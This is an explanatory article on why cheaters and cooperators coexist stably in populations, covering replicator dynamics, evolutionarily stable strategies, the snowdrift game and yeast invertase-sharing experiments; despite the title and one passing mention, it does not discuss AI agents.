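# Stable coexistence of cheaters and cooperators in microbes, animals and AI agents

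## Cheaters, cooperators and the ways their competition can end

Many microbes digest food outside the cell by secreting enzymes that break large molecules into small ones, which they then absorb. A neighbouring cell that makes no enzyme can absorb the small molecules too, and it saves the energy and material needed to make the enzyme. Biologists call the enzyme producer a cooperator and the neighbour a cheater. Cheaters and cooperators coexist in yeast, bacteria, slime moulds, animals and human groups, which raises the question of why one type does not replace the other. The same question arises for AI agents that compete with one another.

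The enzyme is a public good, meaning something that takes resources to make but that others can use without making it. The cost is the growth a producer gives up to make the enzyme, and the benefit is the extra growth a cell gets from using it. Fitness is the rate at which a type reproduces or, where behaviour spreads by imitation, the rate at which others copy it. A type's frequency is its share of the population, so 30 cheaters among 100 cells have a frequency of 30%. A type's frequency rises whenever its fitness exceeds the population's average, even if every cell is growing slowly.

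Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019), in *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, set out the simplest version of the contest. Let *x* be the frequency of cooperators, *b* the benefit, *c* the cost, and *s* the weight of this interaction beside everything else that affects growth. In a well-mixed population both types meet cooperators equally often, so both collect *bx*, but only cooperators pay *c*. A cooperator's fitness is 1 + *s*(*bx* − *c*) and a cheater's is 1 + *sbx*. The replicator dynamics, an equation in which a type's share grows in proportion to its payoff above the population mean, then give

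d*x*/d*t* = −*s c x*(1 − *x*).

The right-hand side is negative whenever both types are present, so cooperators die out from any starting mix. The enzyme's benefit drops out of the equation because cheaters receive as much of it as cooperators do, so the speed of the decline depends on the enzyme's cost and not on its benefit. If cheaters and cooperators coexist stably, at least one of the model's assumptions must be false.

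### What counts as cheating

*Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), a paper about confused terminology in this field, defines cheaters as individuals who do not cooperate, or do less than their fair share, but could still benefit from the cooperation of others. The paper defines cooperation as behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants did not evolve to produce it for them, so producing dung is not cooperation and the beetles that eat it are not cheaters.

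Evolutionary biologists later proposed a stricter definition, under which the trait must actually benefit the cheater and harm the cooperator. Both effects must arise because the cheater receives cooperation that would otherwise have gone to a different recipient. The definition measures both in inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's effect on its own reproduction and on that of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Some cheaters deceive their partners, but neither definition requires intent or deception, so a cell that lacks an enzyme gene can qualify.

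In practice, a suspected cheater meets the definition if it gains an advantage over cooperators when the two are mixed and that advantage comes from what the cooperators contribute.

When the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* starves, its cells gather into clumps and some become spores. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* identifies cheaters by comparing the number of spores a strain makes alone with the number it makes in a mixture. A strain that makes fewer spores alone than the normal strain does is a defector. A strain that makes proportionally more in the mixture than alone is exploiting its partner. A cheater does both, and exploits its partner enough to out-reproduce it. For example, a defector might make 10 spores for every 100 that the normal strain makes when each grows alone. If it makes 60 for every 100 in an equal mixture, it is exploiting the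 normal strain, but it would have to make more than 100 to be a cheater.

Whether a strain cheats can depend on its partner. In *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance*, the *M. xanthus* defector strain DK5208 cheated on the laboratory strain GJV1 but made no spores when mixed with genetically distant natural strains. Calling DK5208 "a cheater" without naming its partner would be misleading.

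A cheater also differs from a strain that has stopped making a public good because the good is useless where it lives. Such a strain takes nothing from its neighbours. Bacteria that infect lungs offer a way to tell the two apart. They secrete pyoverdine, a molecule that binds iron, and recover it through a receptor on the cell surface. According to *Privatisation rescues function following loss of cooperation*, strains that had stopped making pyoverdine kept the receptor only where producers were present. This fits cheating much better than disuse, because there would be little reason to expect that pattern if pyoverdine had become redundant. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from mutations and not from measured growth.

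Weak individuals can also be mistaken for cheaters. A sick or poorly adapted partner contributes little but may gain nothing by doing so. *Cheaters must prosper*, a review of mutualisms (cooperation between species), found many observations of low-quality partners but very little fitness data to support calling any of them cheaters. Emily Jones, a co-lead author of the review, told UC Santa Barbara that a behaviour is cheating only if it benefits one partner and harms the other. Most reports of cheating in mutualisms had not shown both effects.

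A strain can be mistaken for a cheater because its rival is weak. Many strains of *Myxococcus* and of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* do equally well alone but unequally when mixed, as if the winner cooperated with its own kind and exploited everyone else. *Nonadaptive Processes Can Create the Appearance of Facultative Cheating in Microbes* (Smith, Dyken and Velicer, 2014) uses mathematical models to show that harmful mutations can produce the same pattern. For example, a mutation that delays spore formation may do no harm in a group where every cell is equally slow, but put its carriers at a serious disadvantage beside a faster strain. The faster strain gains in the mixture without using anything the slower one contributes, so it isn't cheating.

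Parasites of other species, such as tapeworms, also fall outside the definition, because the host does not supply food as an act of cooperation. Cheating can occur between species, as when an insect takes nectar from a flower without carrying pollen. But the insect and the plant do not compete for places in one population, so the insect cannot replace the plant by out-reproducing it. The question of whether cheaters take over is clearest when cheaters and cooperators belong to the same population.

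Cheaters can do better than the cooperators in their own group and still decline in the population as a whole. West and colleagues give an example with groups of two, in which cooperating produces three times as much fitness as the cooperator gives up, and the pair share the benefit equally. Suppose baseline fitness is 1 and a cooperator gives up 0.1. In a mixed pair, the cheater ends with 1.15 and the cooperator with 1.05. Two cooperators get 1.20 each, and two cheaters get 1.00 each. An individual is therefore 0.05 better off cooperating, whoever its partner is. If pairs form at random in a large population, cooperators spread, even though every cooperator in a mixed pair does worse than its partner. The long-run outcome depends on each type's average fitness across the whole population, so a comparison within one group can be misleading.

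### The possible outcomes

When cheaters and cooperators compete, one type may take over and eliminate the other, or the two may settle at a stable ratio. Their shares may also rise and fall in cycles, or the winner may depend on which type was more common at the start. An experimenter can distinguish most of these outcomes by starting one culture in which cheaters are rare and another in which cooperators are rare.

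| Outcome | A few cheaters among cooperators | A few cooperators among cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaters take over | Cheaters increase | Cooperators decrease |
| Cooperators take over | Cheaters decrease | Cooperators increase |
| Stable ratio | Cheaters increase | Cooperators increase |
| Starting ratio decides | Cheaters decrease | Cooperators decrease |
| Cycles | Shares keep rising and falling | Shares keep rising and falling |

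The table covers the simple cases. Some populations have several stable ratios, and then an experimenter needs more than two starting points.

In Cremer and colleagues' equation, cheaters take over, while the pairs in West and colleagues' example lead to cooperators taking over. The two types can coexist at a stable ratio only if each does better than the other when it is rare, as happens in some cultures of sugar-sharing yeast.

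In *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, Morgan, Quigley and colleagues (2012) found that the starting numbers of cheaters and cooperators can affect which type prevails. They studied the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in a new environment, where many mutations unrelated to cooperation could still improve growth. Such mutations are more likely to arise in the more numerous type. With 99 cooperators for every cheater, about 99 in 100 of these mutations will arise in cooperators, and the descendants of those cells can outgrow the cheaters even though producing the public good slows their growth. Cheaters could fail to invade under these conditions and, to a lesser extent, when the bacteria faced a virulent parasite. By the same reasoning, cheaters would have the advantage if they started out common.

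Cycles can arise when cooperators evolve defences. *The evolution of manipulative cheating* presents a theoretical model in which individuals make others help them at the helpers' expense. Selection can then favour suppression of the manipulation, and the population may oscillate between selfishness, manipulation and suppression. Ostrowski and colleagues compared three scenarios in a diagram that Newswise reproduced. In their "arms race", cheating and resistance to cheating sweep through the population in turn. In their "stalemate", cheating becomes endemic without taking over. In the last scenario, new cheating mutations constantly appear, but selection quickly removes them. A single sample from any of these populations could contain some cheaters and many cooperators, so it would not show which process had produced the mixture.

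These outcomes all describe what share of the population each type makes up. In a collapse, the whole population shrinks towards extinction because too few cooperators remain. When cheaters take over, the population may survive but grow poorly, or it may die out if its members cannot live without the public good. *War and peace*, a review of social interactions in infections, notes that the spread of cheats can lower the fitness of the whole population. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) followed mixtures of cheating and normal *M. xanthus* through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth, and reported that some cheaters persisted while others caused their own extinction.

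### Coexistence does not make cheaters a minority

A stable mixture can contain 1% cheaters or 90%. The ratio settles where the two types have equal fitness. Suppose cheaters grow faster than cooperators when they make up less than 90% of the population, and more slowly when they make up more. A population that starts with a single cheater will then move towards 90% cheaters and return there after a small disturbance. This mixture is as stable as one with 1% cheaters, although it may be far less productive.

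We can therefore know that cheaters and cooperators coexist without knowing what share are cheaters, and the reverse is also true. *Iron acquisition strategies in pseudomonads* reports that bacteria which make no iron-binding molecules of their own can become dominant where those molecules diffuse widely. This finding does not show whether the remaining producers persist at a stable level or are disappearing.

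### Mixtures that only look stable

A slow takeover by cheaters is easy to mistake for coexistence. Suppose cooperators grow 1% more slowly than cheaters in each generation and begin at 90% of the population. After 50 generations they still make up about 84%, and an imprecise count could miss the decline. They fall to 1% after about 680 generations, but many laboratory experiments would end long before then.

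The overall share of cooperators can rise for a while even as cheaters gain in every group. Cremer and colleagues describe this effect in populations made up of many small groups, where groups with more cooperators grow larger. Suppose one group of ten cells has nine cooperators and another has one. The first grows to 1,000 cells and the second to 100, while the cooperators' share falls from 90% to 85% in the first and from 10% to 8% in the second. Across the two groups together, their share rises from 50% to 78%. If the groups never break up and re-form, this rise is temporary, because cheaters continue to gain inside each group. Random births and deaths also matter, especially in small populations, where they can eliminate a type that selection would have preserved.

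Cheaters can also persist when selection always works against them, because mutation keeps producing new ones. Van Dyken, Linksvayer and Wade (2011) modelled this case in *Kin Selection*, assuming that costs and benefits simply add up and that cooperation satisfies Hamilton's rule, which means that the benefit to recipients, multiplied by their relatedness to the cooperator, exceeds the cost. Relatedness here is how much more likely than chance interacting individuals are to share the gene for the behaviour. In the model, each line of cheaters eventually dies out, but selection is never strong enough to keep the population free of them, and their total frequency stays steady.

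By a standard approximation in genetics, the frequency of a rare harmful mutation settles near the rate at which it arises divided by the disadvantage it causes. If one cooperator in a million mutates into a cheater each generation and cheaters suffer a 1% disadvantage, about one individual in 10,000 will be a cheater. If the disadvantage is only 0.01%, about 1% of individuals will be cheaters. Mutation alone can therefore maintain a visible minority of cheaters, but usually a small one unless mutations are frequent or selection against cheaters is weak.

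Cheaters that persist only because mutation keeps producing them would fail the test for a stable ratio. If more of them were added to a population of cooperators, they would decline to their old frequency. In a mixture that selection maintains, cheaters below the stable ratio would increase even if mutation stopped. Their ancestry would also differ, because mutation produces a succession of short-lived cheater lineages, while selection can preserve a single lineage for a very long time.

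Van Dyken and colleagues call the harm done by recurring mutants a "cheater load", and argue that it favours mechanisms for controlling cheaters. *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture* measured a similar load in simulations of patches that each began with ten cooperators. The patches could reach their maximum growth without mutation, but when mutation was included, cheaters arose inside some of them and reduced the number of cooperators that left to found new patches. This happened even where cheaters could not take over in the long run.

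## When a mixture is stable

In Cremer and colleagues' model, cheaters outgrow cooperators by the same margin whatever their proportions. Stable coexistence usually requires negative frequency dependence instead, meaning that a type's relative fitness falls as it becomes more common. Researchers can use game theory to work out which payoffs (the effects of an encounter on an individual's fitness) produce this pattern and what ratio of cheaters to cooperators results.

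### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Male mule deer fight by pushing antlers against antlers, but they do not attack an opponent that turns away. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why more ruthless fighters do not replace such restrained ones. To answer, they introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that, once common, cannot be invaded by any rare alternative.

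Let *E*(*J*, *I*) be the average payoff to an individual that plays strategy *J* against an opponent that plays *I*. Strategy *I* is an ESS if one of these conditions holds for every alternative *J*:

- *E*(*I*, *I*) > *E*(*J*, *I*), or
- *E*(*I*, *I*) = *E*(*J*, *I*) and *E*(*I*, *J*) > *E*(*J*, *J*).

When *J* is very rare, nearly all of its opponents play *I*, so the first condition is usually enough to stop it from spreading. If the two strategies do equally well against *I*, *J* can become more common by chance until its players often meet one another. The second condition ensures that *J* then does worse than *I*.

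A computer simulation in the same paper shows why ties matter. Maynard Smith and Price ran 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting strategies. "Retaliator" fights gently unless its opponent attacks dangerously, and "Mouse" never attacks dangerously. These two never provoke each other, so each averaged 29.0 points against itself and against the other. Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS because no strategy did better against it, but it fails their own second condition because of the tie. Selection would not stop Mouse from becoming more common by chance in a population of Retaliators. Once Mouse exceeded 7%, an exploitative third strategy, which occasionally attacks and keeps attacking opponents that do not hit back, would do better than Retaliator.

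### Following the shares over time

The ESS conditions concern rare invaders and do not describe what happens to a population that starts far from equilibrium. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, supplied the missing dynamics. Suppose each type *i* grows at a rate equal to its payoff *f*ᵢ. The whole population then grows at the average payoff *f̄*, and the type's share *s*ᵢ changes at the rate

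d*s*ᵢ/d*t* = *s*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

This is the general form of the replicator dynamics. Taylor and Jonker noted that payoffs could change the shares through reproduction or because individuals switch to strategies that are doing well. With only cooperators and cheaters, and with *x* as the cooperators' share, the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*_C − *f*_D),

where *f*_C is the cooperators' average payoff and *f*_D the cheaters'. A mixture stays put when the two payoffs are equal. It is stable if cooperators do better just below that share and worse just above it.

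Taylor and Jonker found that, with two strategies, a mixture is stable under the dynamics exactly when it is an ESS. With three or more strategies, this can fail. In one of their examples, a population returns to a three-strategy mixture after a disturbance even though the mixture isn't an ESS. In another, the mixture is an ESS but becomes unstable when generations are separate, because each generation's change overshoots. Some games have no ESS. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) reported that a simulated population playing a three-strategy game without an ESS cycled without settling, much as the three male types of one lizard species appear to do.

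### Why the prisoner's dilemma ends in takeover

In a prisoner's dilemma, a player gets more by cheating, whatever the other player does. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) illustrates this with two people who can each donate blood that the other needs. Donating lowers the donor's payoff by *c* and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, *b*. If both donate, each gets *b* − *c*, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one donates, the donor gets −*c* and the other gets *b*.

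A cheater therefore gets *c* more than a cooperator would against the same partner. When players meet at random, the enzyme equation applies again, and cooperators die out from any starting mix. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, the average payoff falls from 2 when everyone cooperates to 0 when no one does. A lone cooperator among cheaters gets −2 while the cheaters get 0, so cooperation cannot return. Relatedness can change the outcome because partners no longer meet at random.

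### The snowdrift game

Now suppose that a snowdrift blocks the road and traps two people in a car. Clearing it gives each of them a benefit *b*, and the work costs *c* in total. If both shovel, they split the work. If only one shovels, that person does all of it, but both get home. Shovelling counts as cooperating and staying in the car as cheating. The payoffs to each player are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
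|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | *b* − *c*/2 | *b* − *c* |
| Cheater | *b* | 0 |

As long as *b* is greater than *c*, the best reply to a cooperator is to cheat and the best reply to a cheater is to cooperate. In a population with a share *x* of cooperators, the average payoffs are

*f*_C = *x*(*b* − *c*/2) + (1 − *x*)(*b* − *c*) = *b* − *c* + *xc*/2

*f*_D = *xb*.

Setting them equal gives *b* − *c* = *x*(*b* − *c*/2), so the cooperators' share at equilibrium is

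*x*\* = (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*/2).

If *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, the formula gives a mixture of 2/3 cooperators and 1/3 cheaters. If cooperators fall to 50%, they get 2.5 on average and cheaters get 2, so cooperators increase. If cooperators rise to 80%, they get 2.8 and cheaters get 3.2, so cooperators decrease. The mixture is stable because the share of cooperators moves back towards 2/3 from either side.

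At that ratio everyone gets 8/3 on average, compared with 3 if all cooperated. The loss comes entirely from pairs in which nobody shovels. A pair with one shoveller gets the same total payoff as a pair with two, because clearing the snow takes the same total work. One pair in nine consists of two cheaters, who get nothing, so the average is eight-ninths of 3.

With a cost of *c* = 3, cooperators settle at 40% and cheaters are the majority. The table shows how the outcome changes with *c* when *b* = 4.

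| Cost *c* | Cooperators | Cheaters | Average payoff | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 14% | 3.43 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 2.67 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 1.60 | 2.5 |
| 3.8 | 10% | 90% | 0.38 | 2.1 |

All four mixtures are stable. Cheaters outnumber cooperators whenever the cost is more than two-thirds of the benefit. The average payoff falls towards zero as the cost approaches the benefit.

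If the cost exceeds the benefit, the mixture disappears. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 5, two people who share the work still gain 1.5 each, but anyone who shovels alone loses 1. Cheating is then the best response to both cooperators and cheaters, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, give a general rule for games in which mutual cooperation is best for the pair but a cheater gains by exploiting a cooperator. The two types coexist if a cooperator does better against a cheater than another cheater would, and cheaters take over if it does worse.

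### Mutual invasibility

Payoffs are rarely known in a real population, but an experimenter can test whether a mixture is stable by starting one culture with few cheaters and another with few cooperators. If the rare type increases in both cultures, which biologists call mutual invasibility, selection will normally keep both types.

Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, show how the result depends on the payoffs. Let *g*_C be the payoff advantage of a single cooperator among cheaters, and *g*_D that of a single cheater among cooperators. In a two-player game with random meetings, the types coexist if both numbers are positive, and the cooperators' share settles at

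*x*\* = *g*_C/(*g*_C + *g*_D).

In the snowdrift game with *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, a rare cooperator has an advantage of 2 and a rare cheater an advantage of 1, so the formula again gives 2/3 cooperators. The formula can also turn growth measurements into a rough prediction. If cooperators grow 3% faster than cheaters when cooperators are rare, and cheaters grow 1% faster than cooperators when cheaters are rare, it predicts about 75% cooperators.

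The predicted ratio assumes that one type's advantage over the other changes linearly with its share of the population. In sugar-sharing yeast this relationship is curved, so the actual ratio can differ noticeably from the prediction. The invasion test doesn't require linearity, because two types that can each invade the other will not exclude each other in a large population under constant conditions. The test can still miss a stable mixture, because in some populations cooperators persist once they are common but cannot invade when rare.

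### Mixed strategies and mixed populations

The snowdrift equilibrium of 2/3 cooperation can arise in two ways. In a polymorphic equilibrium, two-thirds of individuals always cooperate and the rest always cheat. Alternatively, every individual may play a mixed strategy, cooperating with probability 2/3 at each encounter. Maynard Smith pointed out that either population could be stable. Taylor and Jonker's equation describes both in the same way because it tracks only how often individuals use each action.

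The two make different predictions about individuals:

| Observation | Polymorphic equilibrium | Mixed strategy |
|---|---|---|
| One individual over many encounters | Always cooperates or always cheats | Cooperates about two times in three |
| Offspring of an individual seen cheating | Mostly cheaters, if the behaviour is inherited | Cheat about one time in three |
| After removing everyone seen cheating once | Cheating becomes rare at first | Cheating continues at the same rate |

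A single count of cheating acts cannot distinguish the two populations, because one act in three is cheating in both. A third of individuals are cheaters only in the polymorphic population.

Selection may not favour one arrangement over the other. The Bishop–Cannings theorem states that every action used in a mixed ESS earns the same payoff against that ESS. The payoff to a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs to its actions, weighted by how often it uses each one. If one action earned more than this average, an individual that always chose it would do better than the mixed strategy, which would therefore not be an ESS. Since no action can earn more than the average, all must earn the same. In the snowdrift example, an individual facing opponents who cooperate with probability 2/3 gets 8/3 by cooperating, cheating or mixing the two in any proportion.

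It follows that a mixed ESS can never satisfy the first ESS condition against the actions it contains, because they all tie with it. The second condition must do the work. Suppose that a mutant cooperates with probability *q* instead of 2/3. Against such mutants, the resident strategy does better than they do by

*E*(*I*, *J*) − *E*(*J*, *J*) = 3(2/3 − *q*)².

A square cannot be negative, so the residents have the advantage whether the mutants cooperate too much or too little.

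The theorem also affects how researchers should measure cheating, because cheaters at a stable ratio reproduce no faster on average than cooperators. Comparing the average growth of the two groups would show an advantage for cheaters only when they are rarer than at equilibrium. Individual encounters still differ at the stable ratio, since cheaters get 4 from cooperators and nothing from one another, while cooperators get 3 from one another and 2 from cheaters.

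### Larger groups

Many public goods benefit more than two individuals at once, and whether a mixture is stable then depends on how the benefit grows with the number of contributors. If each contribution adds the same amount to everyone's payoff, a contributor gains the same from its own contribution whatever the others do. Contributing is then either always worthwhile or never worthwhile, so no mixture can be stable.

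If the benefit is nonlinear, the value of one more contribution depends on how many others there are. Consider a group of *n* in which everyone gets *b* if at least one member pays *c*. An extra contribution makes a difference only if none of the other *n* − 1 members contributes, which happens with probability (1 − *x*)^(*n*−1). Contributing and not contributing pay equally when

*b*(1 − *x*)^(*n*−1) = *c*.

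With *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, cooperators settle at 50% in groups of two, 16% in groups of five and 7% in groups of ten. The mixture remains stable as groups grow, but cheaters become a large majority. The 50% for groups of two is lower than in the snowdrift game because contributors here do not share the cost.

Some tasks need several contributors. Suppose that groups of five get the benefit only if at least three members contribute, with *b* = 4 and *c* = 0.8. A contribution is now decisive only when exactly two of the other four contribute, and the payoffs are equal when

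4 × 6*x*²(1 − *x*)² = 0.8.

This equation has two solutions, at about 24% and 76% cooperators. Below 24%, too few others contribute for another contribution to be worthwhile, so cooperators disappear. Above 24%, their share moves towards 76% and stays there. An experimenter who added a few cooperators to a population of cheaters would see them die out and might wrongly conclude that the two types cannot coexist. If *c* were more than 1.5, contributing would never be worthwhile and cheaters would take over from any starting point.

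In a 2012 review of similar public-goods games, Archetti and Scheuring argued that nonlinear benefits can sustain a mix of cooperators and cheaters even when players are unrelated and meet only once.

### Small populations

The equations so far ignore chance, which can eliminate the rarer type from a small population. Suppose the stable share of cheaters is 10%, and 20 randomly chosen individuals found each generation. The chance that none of the founders is a cheater is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even if selection restored the 10% share before each founding, the chance of losing the cheaters within ten generations would be about 73%. With 200 founders, the chance of losing them in any one generation is less than one in a billion.

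If a population loses all its cooperators or all its cheaters, only mutation or migration can bring them back. The more unequal the stable ratio, the greater the risk of losing the rarer type. Cooperators are the rarer type when cooperating greatly reduces an individual's own payoff, so a small population could then lose all its cooperators even though the same payoffs would maintain a mixture in a large one.

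### Gradual changes in investment

The snowdrift game allows only full cooperation or none, but many organisms can vary how much they contribute. Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback showed in 2004 that small changes in investment can then split a uniform population into high and low investors. Biologists call this split evolutionary branching. It is one explanation for how coexisting cooperators and cheaters arise.

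Sasaki and Okada studied the same model and found that the process can also run in reverse. Each player invests an amount *z* between 0 and 1. Both players receive a benefit that depends on their total investment *Z*, and each pays a cost that depends only on its own:

benefit = *b*₁*Z* + *b*₂*Z*²

cost = *c*₁*z* + *c*₂*z*².

The squared terms set the curvature. A negative *b*₂ means that each further unit of investment adds less benefit, and a negative *c*₂ means that each further unit costs less than the last. Under suitable conditions, a uniform population evolves towards an intermediate investment *ẑ*, where a slight increase or decrease no longer brings an immediate gain. The payoff advantage of a rare mutant that invests *z* in that population is

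(*b*₂ − *c*₂)(*z* − *ẑ*)².

If *b*₂ is less than *c*₂, every mutant does worse and the population stays uniform. If *b*₂ is greater than *c*₂, mutants that invest either more or less do better, so the population splits.

The same comparison determines what happens to a population that is already divided. Sasaki and Okada simulated 10,000 individuals who copied more successful ones, with occasional small mutations. In one run (*b*₂ = −1.4, *c*₂ = −1.6), everyone began by investing nothing, investment evolved to about 0.5, and the population then split into full investors and non-investors. In another (*b*₂ = −1.7, *c*₂ = −1), the population began as a mixture of full investors and non-investors, at the ratio that is stable in the ordinary snowdrift game, and the two groups merged at an investment of about 0.5.

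With the payoffs from these runs, splitting lowers the average payoff from 2.6 to 2.3, and merging raises it from 2.65 to 3.25. But Sasaki and Okada found other payoffs for which merging reduced average cooperation, the average payoff or both. They also found that a divided population always merges if each further unit of investment costs more than the last.

A stable mixture of cooperators and cheaters may therefore last only if no intermediate types arise. The all-or-nothing game is a reasonable model for a strain that has lost the gene for an enzyme, because such a strain can't easily evolve back in small steps. The gradual model fits better when mutations slightly raise or lower the amount of enzyme a cell makes.

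### Games between separate roles

In the games described so far, an individual could meet another of its own type in the same role. In other conflicts, the players always have different roles, such as owner and intruder or buyer and seller. Selten (1988) showed in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*, first published in 1980, that a mixed strategy cannot be an ESS in such games.

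By the Bishop–Cannings theorem, if sellers play a mixed strategy, every action in it earns the same against the buyers, so a mutant seller that always uses one of those actions earns as much as the other sellers. In the snowdrift game, mutants who cheated too often were penalised when they met one another. Sellers never meet other sellers, so nothing penalises the mutants as they become more common. Geritz (2011) proves in lecture notes that an ESS in a two-role game requires each role's strategy to be strictly better than any alternative against the other role, and a mixed strategy never is.

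Roles can make the snowdrift mixture unstable even when individuals switch between them. Suppose that a mutant shovels when it is the passenger but not when it is the driver, and that everyone is equally likely to be either. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 2, the mutant averages 8/3 against residents who ignore roles and cooperate with probability 2/3, the same as residents get against one another. But when two mutants meet, exactly one shovels and they average 3, while a resident facing a mutant averages 7/3. The mixture therefore fails the second ESS condition, and the mutants spread. Once everyone follows the mutant's rule, half of all acts are cheating.

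If drivers and passengers instead come from two separate populations, replicator dynamics lead to everyone shoveling in one population and nobody shoveling in the other. Which population shovels depends on the initial share of shovelers in each.

A mixture can persist in a two-role game despite Selten's result. According to *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024), later theorists proposed weaker definitions of stability that allow mixed strategies. One requires residents to do better than mutants in at least one of the two roles.

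A mixture can also persist while its shares keep changing. Suppose sellers can be honest or cheat, and buyers can trust or check. Compared with an honest seller, a cheat gains 1 if the buyer trusts and loses 3 if the buyer checks. Checking costs the buyer 1 but saves 5 if the seller is cheating. Cheating is then profitable only while fewer than 25% of buyers check, and checking is worthwhile only while more than 20% of sellers cheat. When cheats are common, more buyers check, until cheating becomes unprofitable. Cheats then become rarer, buyers stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. Under replicator dynamics, the shares circle around 20% cheats and 25% checkers without settling.

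If a cheat who is caught lost 9 instead of 3, the share of buyers who check at the centre of the cycle would fall from 25% to 10%. The share of cheats there would stay at 20%, because it depends on how much checking costs buyers and how much it saves them.

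## Yeast that share sugar

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, grows best on glucose but can also live on sucrose, or table sugar. Each sucrose molecule is a glucose unit joined to a fructose unit, and the enzyme invertase splits the two apart. The gene *SUC2* encodes invertase. A strain without a working copy of the gene makes no invertase, but it can still absorb the glucose and fructose that other cells release.

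Cells secrete invertase into the thin space between the cell membrane and the cell wall. The enzyme stays there, but most of the sugar it produces leaks out. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, put the loss at about 99%, which leaves about 1% for the cell that made the enzyme. The released sugar is therefore the public good, and the 1% is an example of privatization, in which a producer keeps part of a public good for itself.

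Researchers create cheaters by deleting *SUC2* from an ordinary strain. The two strains then differ in little besides invertase, so it is easier to tell whether a difference in growth comes from cheating. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) grew both strains on scarce glucose with no sucrose to measure how much making invertase reduces fitness. Producers secrete invertase when glucose is scarce, even if it has nothing to digest. Non-producers had a fitness advantage of 4%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points.

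Koschwanez, Foster and Murray (2011), in *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast as a Model*, found that forcing cells to make the enzyme at low glucose reduced their fitness by only 0.35%. The size of this reduction seems to depend on the strain and the growing conditions, and a small change in it can greatly change the ratio at which cheaters and cooperators settle.

### A stable mixture in well-mixed cultures

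In 2009, Jeff Gore, Hyun Youk and Alexander van Oudenaarden grew the two strains together in well-mixed liquid cultures, where cheaters and cooperators had equal access to the sugar that leaked out. They diluted each culture into fresh medium every day so the yeast could keep growing. Some cultures began with few cooperators and others with few cheaters.

The rare strain increased in both cases. A stable mixture requires this property, called mutual invasibility. MIT News' *The games microbes play* quotes Gore as saying, "It doesn't matter where you start." Cooperators settled near 30% and cheaters near 70% when the researchers placed no extra burden on the cooperators.

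The researchers then reduced the amount of histidine, an amino acid that cells need for growth, in the medium. The cheaters could make their own histidine, but the cooperator strain had to absorb it from the medium. The reduction therefore slowed only the cooperators, and their stable share fell. This handicap was separate from the burden of making invertase, but increasing that burden would have much the same effect on the competition, because it would also slow only the cooperators.

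Cooperators also became rarer when the researchers added glucose, which gave cheaters a source of food that did not depend on cooperators.

### Why keeping 1% can be enough

Gore and his colleagues explained these results with a short model. Let *f* be the cooperators' share of the population, *e* the fraction of its sugar that a cooperator keeps, and *c* what a cell loses by cooperating. One unit of sugar is the amount each cell would get if every cell cooperated. A cheater gets *f*(1 − *e*), its share of the sugar that leaks out. A cooperator gets the same amount plus the *e* that it keeps.

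Growth does not rise in proportion to sugar. Yeast grow much faster with a little glucose than with none, but extra glucose helps less and less, so the benefit is concave. The model represents this by raising the amount of sugar to a power *a*:

cheater's payoff = [*f*(1 − *e*)]^*a*

cooperator's payoff = [*e* + *f*(1 − *e*)]^*a* − *c*.

The researchers used *e* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.15. With this value of *a*, doubling a cell's sugar increases its growth by only 11%.

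If growth rose in proportion to sugar (*a* = 1), the cooperator's payoff would exceed the cheater's by *e* − *c*, whatever the value of *f*. Cooperators would take over if the cost were below 0.01, and cheaters if it were above. Without the curve, privatization could determine which type won but could not produce a stable mixture.

With *a* = 0.15, the private 1% helps a producer most when other sugar is scarce. It adds about 0.010 to the producer's growth when cooperators make up 10% of the population, 0.004 at 30%, and 0.0015 when everyone cooperates. Cooperators increase as long as this extra growth exceeds the growth they lose by cooperating. As they become more common, they release more sugar, which reduces the benefit of their private supply until it only just offsets that loss.

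Cooperators and cheaters can coexist if each can invade when rare. A lone cooperator among cheaters gets 0.01^0.15 − *c*, or about 0.50 − *c*, while the cheaters get nothing, so cooperators can invade if the cost is below about 0.50. A lone cheater among cooperators gets 0.99^0.15, or about 0.9985, while the cooperators get 1 − *c*, so cheaters can invade if the cost is above about 0.0015. The table shows the predicted mixture at several costs.

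| Cost *c* | Cooperators | Cheaters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 72% | 28% |
| 0.004 | 31% | 69% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 100% |

A cost of about 0.004 gives 30% cooperators, matching the experiment. Cheaters are a minority only at costs below about 0.0027, a tiny part of the range that allows coexistence. They exceed 90% of the population over about 98% of that range, although real costs probably lie near its lower end.

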